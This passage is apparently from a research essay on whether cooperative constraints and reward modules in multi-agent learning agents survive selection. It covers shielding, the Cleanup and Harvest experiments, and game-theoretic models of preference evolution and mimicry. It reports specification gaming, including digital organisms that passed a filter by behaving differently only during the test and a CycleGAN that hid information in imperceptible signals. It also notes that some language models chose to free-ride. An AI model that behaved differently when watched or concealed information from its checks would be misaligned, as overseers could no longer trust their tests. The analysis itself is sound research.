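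Shielding puts a filter, called a shield, between the agent and its environment. The shield checks each action the agent proposes against a written rule and replaces any action the rule forbids. It can depend on the situation more flexibly than a fixed list of forbidden actions. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) stresses that shielding works both during learning and after deployment. The paper splits the job among several shields using assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each component's guarantee may rest on assumptions about the others. If the agents have different owners, one owner could invalidate such a guarantee by removing a shield. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a later paper on the same approach.

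Freezing a module means excluding its weights from training. The module's output for a given input then stays the same, but the rest of the agent can still learn to ignore that output, just as it can with an unchanged λ.

Some shields are soft priors, despite their name. *Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chatterji and Acar, 2024) gives each agent a shield that rates actions by how likely they are to comply with a rule. The shield multiplies the agent's probability for each action by that rating, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The table shows the outcome when cooperating is rated 1 and defecting is rated either 0.1 or 0.

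| Agent's own probability of defecting | After the shield, rating 0.1 | After the shield, rating 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 0% |
| 90% | 47% | 0% |
| 99% | 91% | 0% |

When the shield rates defection at 0.1, it divides the odds of defecting by ten, but an agent can offset this by learning to give defection higher odds before the shield is applied. Chatterji and Acar discourage this with a penalty on unsafe behaviour during training. They prove that a shielded agent is at least as safe as the same agent without its shield, but only in expectation, so any single step may still break the rule. To get a strict guarantee, the designer has to rate the forbidden action at exactly zero.

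They tested their shields in several games, including a version of the public goods game in which each player decides whether to put coins into a common pot, and the program multiplies the pot and divides it equally. They report that shields reduced violations and significantly improved cooperation, and that shielding only some of the agents could still make the group considerably safer. The designer can write any norm as the rule in these experiments, so shields can make agents cooperate, but the designer has to know which action is the cooperative one.

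### Free-riding by inaction

Knowing which action to forbid is harder in Cleanup, a simulated game in which apples keep growing only if some players leave the orchard to clean a polluted river. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) explains that players receive an immediate reward only for harvesting apples and can't harvest while they clean. They can also fire a punishing beam at one another. A designer who wants peaceful agents might first mask that beam.

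Suppose there are five players, and one step of cleaning makes two extra apples grow, which the five share equally. The cleaner gets 0.4 of an apple. A step of harvesting brings it one apple, so harvesting earns the player 0.6 of an apple more, although the group would gain from the cleaning. Banning attacks with the beam changes none of these payoffs, so a player can obey the ban perfectly, never clean, and live off the others' work.

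Hughes and colleagues showed in 2018 that trained agents benefit from such free-riding, in an experiment that *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) summarises. They used a hard constraint to make some agents defectors, removing their ability to clean, and gave the rest a small group reward. An agent among four cooperators earned more if it couldn't clean.

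Masking the beam may even make matters worse, because the threat of a hit can deter free-riding. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), which uses Cleanup and a related game, the target of a hit loses 50 points and the player who fires the beam loses 1. A free-rider earning 0.6 points a step needs about 83 steps to make up for one hit. If the others punish more often than that, cleaning becomes the better choice.

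The designer could require cleaning instead, for example by making every player fire its cleaning beam once every ten steps. But the beam works only at short range, so a player could fire it in the middle of the orchard, clean nothing and keep harvesting. A rule about the amount of pollution removed would close this gap if the designer notices it before the players learn to exploit it in training.

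### Satisfying the letter of a constraint

Optimizers were finding such gaps long before current AI systems. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects dozens of cases from researchers who work with evolutionary search. In one, Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms (small programs that copy themselves) evolve to tolerate frequent mutations. He wanted to keep them from also evolving to copy themselves faster, so his system paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

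Copying rates stayed flat for a while and then began to rise, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. In response, the organisms only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. One that did a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then copy faster than its ancestors. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

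The organisms had no foresight. They evolved to pass the test because variants that happened to pass it left more copies. Ofria's first two filters constrained behaviour only during a test, so selection favoured organisms that behaved differently outside it. His last filter directly constrained the behaviour he cared about, and it continued to work.

Gradient descent can do the same. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, examined a system that learned to turn aerial photographs into street maps and maps back into photographs. Its training score included a term that rewarded it for returning a photograph unchanged after turning it into a map and back. The designers hoped this would force the map to represent what was in the photograph. Although this term was not a hard constraint, the system satisfied it almost perfectly. In one case it even restored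 a pattern of black dots on a white roof that the map showed as solid grey.

The map contained the dots in a faint, fine-grained signal that people can't see. Chu and colleagues found that adding random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the reconstruction about as much as any noise could. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG file also destroyed the reconstruction. Many different photographs correspond to the same map, so the visible map alone could not determine the original photograph, and training found a way to hide the missing details in the map. This required two networks to adapt to each other, with one hiding the signal and the other becoming more sensitive to it.

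Chu and colleagues considered giving the system an extra channel for the leftover information so that it wouldn't have to hide it. Similarly, a cooperative agent could be given a permitted way to pursue its own payoff. This might reduce the pressure to break a constraint, but the agent would still gain by breaking it.

### When the constraint lowers the score

Developers can still reject a hard constraint that holds throughout training, because they compare finished designs. d'Ascoli and colleagues measured how freezing affected the accuracy of their image classifier. With its first ten attention layers frozen in their initial local arrangement, the network classified 78.6% of test images correctly, compared with 82.2% when those layers could change and 79.1% for a standard transformer. With only a tenth of the training data, the frozen network reached 54.3%, the standard transformer 47.8%,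 and the version that started local but could change 59.7%. A developer choosing by accuracy would pick the soft prior in both cases.

Larger systems have moved in the same direction. Gruver and colleagues list the 2021 version of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, among the successes of building equivariance into an architecture. Vadgama and colleagues note that the 2024 version instead learns its equivariance from transformed copies of the training data. The constraint disappeared because people designed the new version without it, not because a training algorithm broke it.

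If a shield makes agents contribute in the public goods game, each agent's owner can gain by removing it. Suppose two players have one coin each, and the game multiplies the pot by 1.5 before dividing it equally. Two shielded agents earn 1.5 each. If one owner removes the shield and that agent keeps its coin, it earns 1.75 and its partner earns 0.75. If both owners remove the shield and both agents keep their coins, each earns 1. Removing the shield therefore gains an owner 0.25 whatever the other owner does, so the owners now face the social dilemma that the agents faced before.

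At that level, the remedy has to change what the owners earn. If shielded agents could recognise an unshielded agent and refuse to play with it, that agent would have only its single coin. Keeping the shield would then earn 0.5 more than removing it, as long as shielded partners were available.

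## Evolved reward modules in the Cleanup and Harvest games

Whether evolutionary search removes the part of an agent that makes it cooperate depends on the score it selects by. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* shows this most clearly. Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind evolved a small reward module inside learning agents. In some runs they selected modules by what a single agent earned, and in others by what its whole group earned.

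### Two games and a two-part agent

Wang and colleagues used Cleanup, the game with the polluted river, and another game, Harvest. In both, five players move around a grid for 1,000 steps, earn 1 point for each apple they eat, and can fire the punishing beam. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) gives the detailed rules of both games.

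A Cleanup episode starts with too much waste in the river for apples to grow, so at least one agent has to clean before any can eat. New waste then appears every other step on average, until waste covers 40% of the river.

In Harvest, which has no river, an apple can grow back only if other apples remain nearby. The probability of regrowth per step is 0.005 with one apple nearby, 0.02 with two and 0.05 with three or more, so regrowth takes an average of 200 steps with one apple nearby and 20 with three. A player who eats the last apple in an area gains 1 point and ends growth there for the rest of the episode. Players therefore cooperate by leaving apples uneaten, rather than by doing unrewarded work as in Cleanup.

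Each agent has a policy network, which chooses its actions, and a much smaller reward network, or reward module. The module takes in five numbers, one for each player's recent earnings, and adds an internal reward to the agent's points from the game.

Recent earnings are a running total that shrinks by 2.5% a step, so an apple counts for half as much after about 27 steps. The reward network has two hidden units and only 14 adjustable numbers. Depending on those numbers, other players' apples may raise an agent's reward, lower it or leave it unchanged.

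The agents changed on two time-scales. During play, gradient descent trained the policy network to raise the sum of points and internal reward, without changing the reward network. Over a longer period, population-based training selected agents by their points alone and randomly changed the reward networks and training settings. Each copy of a selected agent also inherited the learned policy. Each episode used five agents drawn from a population of 50. As in Dridi and Akçay's mathematical model, the agents learned from a modified reward while selection acted on the real one.

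### What each version achieved

| Who played together | Reward network | Score used to select it | Cleanup, group total | Harvest, group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random players | None | – | About 0 | About 400 |
| Random players | One per agent | Agent's own points | No better | Moderately better |
| Players of similar cooperativeness | None | – | No better | No better |
| Players of similar cooperativeness | One per agent | Agent's own points | Very high | Very high |
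| Random players | One shared by all five | Group's total points | Very high | Very high |

In Harvest, a group collects the baseline of 400 when everyone eats as fast as possible. Groups with shared networks did about as well as the hand-designed agents of Hughes and colleagues.

To match agents by cooperativeness, the program ranked them and grouped those with similar ranks. In Cleanup, it ranked them by how many steps they had spent cleaning in their last episode. In Harvest, it ranked them by how far their earnings fell below the group average, which can't distinguish restraint from incompetence. The program took these measurements itself, so the matching did not rely on signals that agents could fake.

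Matching alone did not help, probably because its benefit came too late. An agent that cleaned got better partners in its next episode, but reinforcement learning credits an action only with rewards from the same episode. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) supports this explanation. In its mathematical model, learners become more cooperative when they decide whether to keep a partner based on how that partner behaved, provided that the starting population varies enough. Learners who always stay or always switch end up defecting. In Wang and colleagues' version, the reward network could supply an immediate reward when other players ate apples.

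Another version of the reward network used the points each player expected to earn instead of its recent earnings. When shared, this forward-looking version beat the baseline but was generally less successful and less stable than the one that used recent earnings, probably because the agents first had to learn to predict their earnings.

### One module under two scores

In the earlier example, where each step of cleaning grows two extra apples for five players to share, a player who cleans instead of harvesting loses 0.6 of a point but adds 1 to the group's total. A reward network that rewards its agent when other players get apples will lead the agent to clean. Selection favours that network if it is based on the group's total, but works against it if it is based on the agent's own points.

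Matching cleaners with other cleaners achieves a similar result in a different way. If all five players clean for a step, each gives up one apple and receives two, for a net gain of 1 point.

Selection can also mix the two scores, as in *Group-level selection avoids the tragedy of the commons* (2020). Its simulated agents play a public goods game in which the program multiplies the pot by m. The paper gives an agent's own payoff a weight of i in its score and the group's average the remaining 1 − i. In a group of five, contributing one coin changes the player's own payoff by m/5 − 1 and the group average by (m − 1)/5. Contributing therefore raises the mixed score when

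m > 1 + 4i

With purely individual scoring, i = 1 and the threshold is 5, the same value at which cooperation appeared in the simulations. The threshold fell as the weight on group scoring increased. In the cleaning example, m is 2, so the group's result would have to make up more than three quarters of the score.

The two games produced different shared networks. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights ended near zero, and Wang and colleagues concluded that it was enough for agents to find others' earnings rewarding. In Harvest, both weights became large, with opposite signs. The researchers suggest that Harvest required a more complex rule to stop players from over-exploiting the apples.

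### What the shared module never faced

These results explain how a cooperative module can originate, but they are much weaker evidence about how long it lasts. The shared networks were selected on group totals throughout training. With individual selection and random matching, cooperation never developed in Cleanup, so that condition could not test whether it would last.

One part of the design gives some evidence about durability. Even when the agents shared a reward network, the program copied their policy networks according to each agent's own points. A policy that left the cleaning to others would have earned more and been copied more often, yet the groups still reached high totals. Gradient descent probably kept undoing this advantage by using the shared reward network to retrain every copy to help. Selection on individual points couldn't change that reward network.

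Selection could have weakened the module's influence by lowering a policy's learning rate, which also evolved based on individual points. A free-rider with a learning rate near zero would barely have responded to the internal reward, but it would also have stopped learning anything else. Mutations changed the rate by only 20% at a time, so a hundredfold cut would have taken about 21 downward mutations.

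### When only some players have the trait

A module under individual selection would soon differ from one agent to the next, so it matters how agents with the trait fare among those without it. Hughes and colleagues tested this with inequity aversion, a preference for equal outcomes that economists use to explain human behaviour in laboratory games. They subtracted a penalty from each agent's reward:

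penalty = α × (average lead of the others over the agent) + β × (average lead of the agent over the others)

The averages cover the four other players, and any player who isn't ahead counts as zero. The first term resembles envy and the second resembles guilt. The best settings found were α = 5 and β = 0.05.

In Cleanup, groups of five agents with guilt earned a large total reward, with two of them doing much of the cleaning. Cleaning relieves guilt because it lets the others catch up. But guilt worked only if a large share of the players had it, and Hughes and colleagues call agents with guilt "quite exploitable". Envy didn't help in Cleanup, since hitting a free-rider doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

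In Harvest, giving all five players guilt helped only slightly, while a single envious player was enough to make the harvest sustainable. Suppose the envious player has recent earnings of 0 and the other four have 5 each. Its penalty is 25 points a step. If it fires at one of them, it loses 1 point and its target falls far behind, so the penalty drops to 22.5. This reduction exceeds the 1 point lost, so firing raises the player's internal reward within a step. The beam also hits players who have been eating quickly. However, the fines cancelled much of the group's gain.

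Selection on individual points might treat guilt and envy differently. A few guilty agents among free-riders would do work that earns them no points, and so leave fewer copies. An envious agent loses 1 point per hit while its target loses 50, so it may outscore the players it hits. But if envy spread, the whole group could lose heavily. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained seven inequity-averse agents on a similar game, and the group ended up with −1,935 points per episode. Each hit costs the group 51 points, so the agents must have hit one another at least 38 times per episode.

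A fixed preference can also fail without selection. In the Harvest experiments of *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, group reward for inequity-averse agents peaked early, but by the end of training they were stripping the map of apples. Agents with no social preference did the same, so the decline in reward may simply reflect both kinds learning to harvest faster.

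### Who does the cleaning

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, measured how the burden of cooperating varies with an agent's social preferences. They trained populations of 30 agents and gave each agent a fixed angle that set its preferred balance between its own reward and the others'. An angle of 0° favors only the agent's own reward, and 90° favors only the others'. Their version of Harvest, HarvestPatch, divides the apples into separate patches.

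| Average angle in a mixed population | Cleanup, group total | HarvestPatch, group total |
|---|---|---|
| 75° | 1,939 | 1,168 |
| 60° | 319 | 861 |
| 45° | 6 | 764 |
| 30° | 2 | 659 |

In one successful Cleanup population, agents with larger angles cleaned more, by about 17 units of pollution per episode for every ten degrees. They also tended to see the others earn more relative to themselves. If selection acted on individual points, it would therefore tend to remove the most altruistic agents first. The table suggests that cooperation in Cleanup would then collapse after a fairly modest fall in the average angle, whereas HarvestPatch would decline gradually. (McKee and colleagues trained each population separately, so none of them actually lost altruism over time.)

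The burden of cooperation can be extremely uneven even when all agents have the same preference. In the most productive Cleanup groups of Mohamed and colleagues, every agent gained internal reward when the others did well. These groups collected 1,530 apples per episode, but the two poorest of the five agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. Groups with another design split both the work and the apples almost equally but collected about 12% fewer apples. Equal shares would give selection less existing inequality to act on, though an agent could still gain if it stopped cleaning.

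In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), players exchange shares of their rewards, and one learns to clean full-time. It harvests no apples but receives part of the reward for every apple the others eat. If a reward module only gave this agent internal reward for the others' apples, its own score would be zero because it harvests nothing. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) similarly objects that self-interested agents may have no rational reason to adopt internal social rewards, and proposes voluntary transfers of real reward instead.

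### The change-of-unit experiment

To test directly whether cooperation lasts, researchers could first evolve shared reward networks using group point totals, as Wang and colleagues did, until the groups cleaned reliably. They would then give each of the 50 agents its own copy of the successful network and keep drawing groups at random. The program would now copy or discard each network according to its own agent's points rather than the group's total.

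Selection would still favour cooperation if only the score changed. If all five players still shared one network and the program scored it by the points of a randomly chosen player, its average score would be a fifth of the group's total. A selfish network can gain from other players' cooperation only if the players in a game have different networks.

Two control groups would help interpret the result. One would continue with group scoring, to show how much the reward networks change without the new pressure. The other would keep the reward networks frozen while individual selection continued on the policies and their learning rates. If cleaning declined in this group too, the agents would be bypassing an intact module. Restoring the original network to agents that had stopped cleaning, then retraining them, would show whether the module could bring cleaning back.

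The second phase might have to be long. Wang and colleagues' mutations changed a reward network's numbers by 0.1, at a rate of 0.1. If that rate applies to each number separately, reducing a weight from 1 to 0 takes about 100 rounds of copying along one line of descent, even if every mutation goes downward. The program also waited 4 million steps before it copied agents. If it waited that long every time, only about 37 rounds would fit in the 150 million steps after which the researchers examined the networks. Cooperation could survive a second phase of that length because too few mutations had occurred. Existing differences among the evolved networks, or a higher mutation rate, could speed up the loss of cooperation.

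The existing results suggest that individual selection would eventually remove cleaning, since it never supported cleaning under random matching. Harvest is harder to predict because agents with individually selected networks did moderately better there than agents without networks.

### Later work that comes close

No study published between 2019 and 2026 appears to have taken reward signals that evolved for cooperation and then selected them for something else. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) provides much of the method needed, since it evolves reward signals under several different goals with a variant of population-based training. But it selects each set of signals by the same goal throughout.

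In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) put a newcomer among frozen agents with built-in social preferences and trained it on its own reward alone. In games where the best action depends on what the partner does, the newcomer learned to adapt to its partners. In the others, which included a prisoner's dilemma, it settled on a single policy for all partners. That policy was presumably to defect, the better choice in any single encounter. This shows how a selfishly trained agent responds to cooperative partners, but the frozen agents could not change in response to being exploited.

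Selection on individuals can increase helping when the benefits go to relatives. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024), simulated agents reproduced continuously without any group score and evolved to feed their offspring. As feeding became more common, the agents also directed it more selectively to their own young. Anyone running the change-of-unit test would have to keep copies of the same network from meeting more often than chance, because relatedness might otherwise sustain the cooperation.

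For agents without a reward module, *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* gives an equation for how established cooperation disappears. If an agent cooperates with probability x and meets partners at random, then in the shortest episodes the model considers:

rate of change of x = −4 × learning rate × cost of cooperating × x²(1 − x)²

The rate is negative for every x between 0 and 1, so cooperation always declines, but it declines very slowly when x is close to 1 because, as with a strong soft prior, the agent rarely tries defecting. Falling from 99% to 90% cooperation takes about seven times as long as falling from 90% to 50%. An agent that almost always cooperates can therefore look stable for most of an experiment and then stop cooperating fairly quickly.

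Language models can also become less cooperative without any training. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested current models over repeated trials of a game based on Cleanup. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning, but GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna and two other models cleaned less in later trials and earned less. After a successful trial, some agents explicitly decided to rely on others to clean.

The strongest evidence that individual selection doesn't always favour a selfish module comes from two-player repeated games, a simpler setting than Cleanup and Harvest. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) let selection act on learning rules according to each player's own long-run payoff. Selfish learning was unstable in most of the classic games, and selection favoured rules that included regard for the other player.

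In those games, the same two players interact repeatedly while they learn, so an agent that gives its partner a reason to cooperate can recover what it gave up. A cleaner in Wang and colleagues' experiment shares the benefit of its work with four others and is placed in a new random group for the next episode. The change-of-unit experiment could add a condition that keeps the same five players together but still scores each one individually. If cooperation survived in that condition but not under random matching, the cleaners would be recovering what they gave up through repeated contact.

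## Economic models of preferences under selection

Even without repeated contact, a cooperator may recover what it gives up in a single encounter if others can see that it is inclined to cooperate and treat it better for that reason. Economists have studied this possibility in models where each agent acts on a built-in preference, which may include concern for others, envy or a taste for revenge. But selection copies agents according to their material payoff, meaning what they actually earn. Güth and Yaari pioneered this method in 1992, and Güth later named it the indirect evolutionary approach. Dridi and Akçay's model of evolving reward weights has the same structure.

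### Preferences that others can see

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, considered situations where people do better if they can commit themselves to something they will later want to get out of. A conscience can provide the commitment, as long as others can tell who has one. Frank used blushing as an example. A blush can expose a lie, which hurts the liar at that moment, but people who need a partner they can trust will prefer one who is known to blush.

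In the donation game, an agent can give up 1 point to give its partner 3. Suppose that everyone can see everyone else's preference, and that a share q of the agents are conditional helpers, who help only one another. A conditional helper earns 2 points when it meets another and 0 otherwise, or 2q on average. Selfish agents earn 0, so conditional helpers spread even though pairs form at random.

An agent that helps everyone gets no such benefit. Its selfish partners can see its preference, but they have no reason to help in response. McAvoy and colleagues describe this in terms of two effects of a social preference. It directly lowers an agent's payoff by changing the agent's own choices, and it can indirectly raise the payoff by changing how the opponent reacts. Making λ visible would therefore protect it among selfish agents only if some of them became more helpful on seeing it.

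Selection doesn't always favour kindness when preferences are visible, either. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, showed that in almost every game, selection favours some departure from caring only about one's material payoff. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, mention firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. A manager whose contract visibly rewards sales as well as profits makes more profit than one rewarded for profits alone, because the rival produces less in response. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, cite models in which aggressive bargaining and vengefulness survive.

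Cooperation does better when selection can draw on every possible preference. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showed in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007) that if agents can see one another's preferences often enough, the only stable outcomes are efficient ones, which give the players the largest possible total payoff. The reasoning uses what game theorists call a secret handshake. In a population of defectors, a few newcomers could defect against everyone else but cooperate with one another. They would do as well as the defectors when they met defectors, and better when they met one another.

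### Preferences that nobody can see

If preferences are hidden, a partner can't respond to them, so they affect an agent's payoff only through its own actions. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, found that in a large set of such environments, selection leads the population to purely self-interested preferences from any starting mix. In the working-paper version, they also report that when agents interact in subgroups and can see one another's preferences, concern for how others are doing may displace pure self-interest.

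Dekel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about behaviour. When preferences are hidden and agents are paired at random, a stable population must play a Nash equilibrium of the material game, meaning that no agent could earn more by changing only its own action. The donation game has only one Nash equilibrium, in which nobody helps. This result is the most general form of the sceptical argument, since it applies to any built-in preference, however it arose.

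However, the result is about what agents do, so it allows preferences that don't affect behaviour, such as a λ of 0.2 in the donation game. It also depends on the models' standard assumptions, including that agents with higher payoffs always become more common. Without that assumption, several biases can survive unseen because each roughly compensates for the others' errors, as in work that Heller and Mohlin mention.

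### "What if everyone did this?"

Alger and Weibull kept preferences hidden but dropped random pairing. Their measure of assortment equals r when one of the types is very rare. They found that selection favours a preference that mixes self-interest with a moral question, namely what the agent would earn if its partner acted the same way. They call an agent with this preference *homo moralis*:

utility = (1 − κ) × (own payoff) + κ × (own payoff if the partner did the same)

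The weight κ is the agent's degree of morality. At κ = 0 the agent is purely selfish, and at κ = 1 it does whatever would be best if both players did it.

In the donation game, let b be the benefit of receiving help and c the cost of giving it. The agent helps with probability x and its partner with probability y. The agent's own payoff is by − cx, and it would be bx − cx if the partner did the same. So

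utility = (1 − κ)(by − cx) + κ(bx − cx) = (1 − κ)by + (κb − c)x

The agent has no control over the first term, (1 − κ)by. The second rises with x if κb is greater than c and falls if κb is less than c. The agent therefore helps whenever κb > c, whatever it expects its partner to do. If κ equals r, this condition is Hamilton's rule.

To see why selection favours κ = r, suppose almost everyone takes the same action and a rare newcomer takes a different one. The newcomer meets its own type with probability r and a resident otherwise, so its average payoff is (1 − r) times what its action earns against the residents' action, plus r times what it earns against itself. This is the *homo moralis* formula with κ = r. Residents with κ = r already take the action that maximises this payoff, so a newcomer that acts differently can't do better. If the residents' κ is above or below r, a newcomer may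 be able to invade, as these results for b = 3 and c = 1 show.

| Assortment r | Residents' κ | Residents do | Residents earn | A rare agent that does the opposite earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Don't help | 0 | −0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Help | 2 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | Don't help | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Help | 2 | 1.5 |

The theorem guarantees that κ = r is stable when agents with that preference have a single best response to their own behaviour. It also guarantees that a population behaving differently is unstable, but only if that population settles on a single way of behaving and selection can act on a wide enough range of preferences.

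In the donation game, any κ above 1/3 leads to the same behaviour, so selection can't favour 0.5 over 0.9 or the reverse. Selection can favour one value over another in games where agents choose how much to contribute. In Alger and Weibull's public-goods example, each increase in κ raises the contribution a little, and only the contribution at κ = r is stable. In one of their prisoner's dilemmas, with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2, agents always defect up to κ = 1/4, randomise between 1/4 and 2/3, and always cooperate from 2/3. At κ = 1/2, they cooperate two-thirds of the time.

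The stable κ depends on assortment and not on the payoffs, so a greater temptation to defect doesn't lower it. However, the same κ may then be too small to produce any help.

This is good news for built-in cooperation, but κ is not quite the same as λ. An agent with linked states responds to its partner's actual payoff, which makes it an altruist in Alger and Weibull's terms. The two preferences give the same threshold in the donation game but can lead to very different behavior in other games. In an example they credit to Ariel Rubinstein, two players each choose A or B. If they choose differently, A earns 2 and B earns 1, and otherwise both get nothing. In a country where everyone chooses A, a visitor with κ = 1 picks each option half the time, because that would be best if both players did it. The local player then earns 1 on average. A selfish visitor and a complete altruist would both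 choose B, so the local would earn 2. The theorem therefore doesn't show that selection would preserve a λ equal to r in every game.

Assortment can arise even when people can't see each other's preferences, as it does between siblings. Alger and Weibull also imagine business graduates who find a partner among their classmates half the time. If a new ethics course influences 40 students in a class of 100, the assortment among those 40 is about 0.2, which is too low for helping to survive in the donation game.

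The model also predicts that a person who faces different levels of assortment in different settings will be quite moral within the family and quite selfish in a large anonymous market. If agents can recognise groups, it predicts some morality within a group and none between groups. A designer who gives an agent one fixed weight for all its dealings should therefore expect selection to work against that agent wherever assortment is too low.

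### Mimics

In Alger and Weibull's model, agents gain nothing by pretending to be moral, because they can't see each other's preferences or choose their partners. In models where preferences are visible, agents can gain by pretending, because an agent that shows the signs of a cooperative preference without having one gets help from others without helping in return.

Suppose a share g of the population are genuine conditional helpers, a share m are mimics who show the same sign, and the rest are openly selfish. In the donation game, genuine helpers receive 3g and give up g + m, so they earn 2g − m. Mimics earn 3g, and openly selfish agents earn 0. Mimics always earn more than genuine helpers, and when mimics are more than twice as numerous as genuine helpers, genuine helpers also earn less than openly selfish agents.

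Robson and Samuelson argued in 2011 that the indirect evolutionary approach is incomplete if it just assumes that preferences are visible, because signals of a preference and the reactions to them also evolve. Others may mimic a successful signal until it is no longer informative and a new one replaces it.

One reply is that mimicry may be expensive. In Heller and Mohlin's model, agents evolve both a preference and a level of cognitive sophistication. Sophistication has a cost, but it gives an agent some chance of deceiving a less sophisticated partner about its preference and its intentions. When no deception occurs, both partners see each other's preferences. For games that have a way to punish defectors and no coincidental ties between payoffs, Heller and Mohlin prove that an efficient outcome is stable exactly when

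gain from defecting < cost of sophistication ÷ chance that it deceives the least sophisticated

With several levels of sophistication, the lowest of these ratios determines whether mutual helping is stable. In the donation game, the gain from defecting is 1 point. If extra sophistication lowers an agent's payoff by 0.3 points and deceives a naive partner 20% of the time, the ratio is 1.5 and mutual helping is stable. If the deception works half the time, the ratio is 0.6 and mutual helping isn't stable. The paper also proves that only efficient outcomes can be stable, so universal defection isn't stable in that case either. The result assumes that equally sophisticated agents can see each other's preferences, which lets cooperators of the same level recognise one another reliably.

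Hopkins proposed another reply in 2014, in which helping is itself the costly signal and attracts better partners. A mimic then has to help to look helpful. But this works only when potential partners can see the help. Ofria's digital organisms passed his test by behaving differently during the test, and an agent could likewise help in public and defect in private.

Imperfect detection of preferences can be enough to destabilize defection, depending on how informative the signals are. Dekel and colleagues found that a strict Nash equilibrium, such as universal defection in the donation game, can become unstable if agents receive, even very rarely, a signal that fully reveals their partner's preference. Pardo (2017) showed in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* that an almost uninformative signal never has this effect, no matter how often agents receive it.

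Suppose conditional helpers are 1% of the population in a donation game. If both partners learn each other's true preferences in one encounter out of twenty, and conditional helpers help only when they learn that their partner is one too, they gain slightly and never lose. If they instead help everyone who shows a sign shared by 60% of conditional helpers and 40% of selfish agents, they receive about 0.02 points per encounter and give up 0.40.

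Agents could also inspect their partners. Heller and Mohlin mention a working paper by Gauer and Kuzmics (2016) in which players can spend effort to find out an opponent's preference. The benefit of inspecting shrinks as mimics become rare. If an inspection lowers a helper's payoff by 0.05 points and exposing a mimic saves the helper 1 point, inspecting is worthwhile only while more than 5% of the agents showing the sign are mimics. Below that level, helpers who weigh only their own payoff would stop inspecting, and mimics could spread again. Inspection may take less effort for software agents that can read each other's code.

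### Newer models, including models of AI

Recent work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) lets preferences affect whom agents pair up with as well as how they play. Selfish preferences protect an agent from exploitation but can leave it stuck in an inefficient outcome, while a preference for the largest joint payoff can sustain efficient play. The paper shows that either kind of preference can still fail to prevail. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) applies selection to the models of the world that agents use to learn. These models may be wrong. Agents update their beliefs, which changes what they want to do, but they can't replace the model they started with.

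Ely and Szentes (2024) come closest to the sceptic's concern about AI, because they study AI built into machines that copy themselves. In their model, AI that promotes its own reproduction can spread at the expense of efficient production, especially when others can't fully see how it works.

Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model people who choose an AI agent to act for them in a prisoner's dilemma. A moral AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI leaves its user free to cooperate or defect. Each player sees which AI the other picked before acting. Some people are selfish, and others are conditional cooperators who get extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation. Nobody can see which type a person is, and pairs form at random. Selection acts on people's preferences, and AI systems become more or less common only because people adopt or abandon them.

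The donation game can illustrate the main result. Suppose 40% of the population are conditional cooperators, who get 2 extra points of satisfaction from mutual helping. Without AI, they would help only if they expected at least half of their partners to help. Because they make up less than half of the population, nobody helps. Everyone earns 0, so selection favors neither group.

Now the moral AI becomes available. Selfish people can't use it to fake cooperation, since anyone who adopts it has to cooperate. Conditional cooperators can safely help a moral-AI user, so adopting the AI brings in help from them. In equilibrium, five-eighths of conditional cooperators adopt it and no selfish people do. Everyone's material payoff rises, but selfish people earn 0.75 while conditional cooperators average 0.31, because selfish people can exploit moral-AI users. Selection therefore reduces the share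 of conditional cooperators toward 20%, where adopting the AI is no longer worthwhile. Everyone then earns 0 again, with half as many conditional cooperators as before.

Ao and Wu call this technology "self-liquidating". They note that the outcome resembles Hendrycks's prediction that competition will favour less constrained AI, but comes about for almost the opposite reason. People adopt the moral AI because it is constrained, and its success then reduces the number of people who want it.

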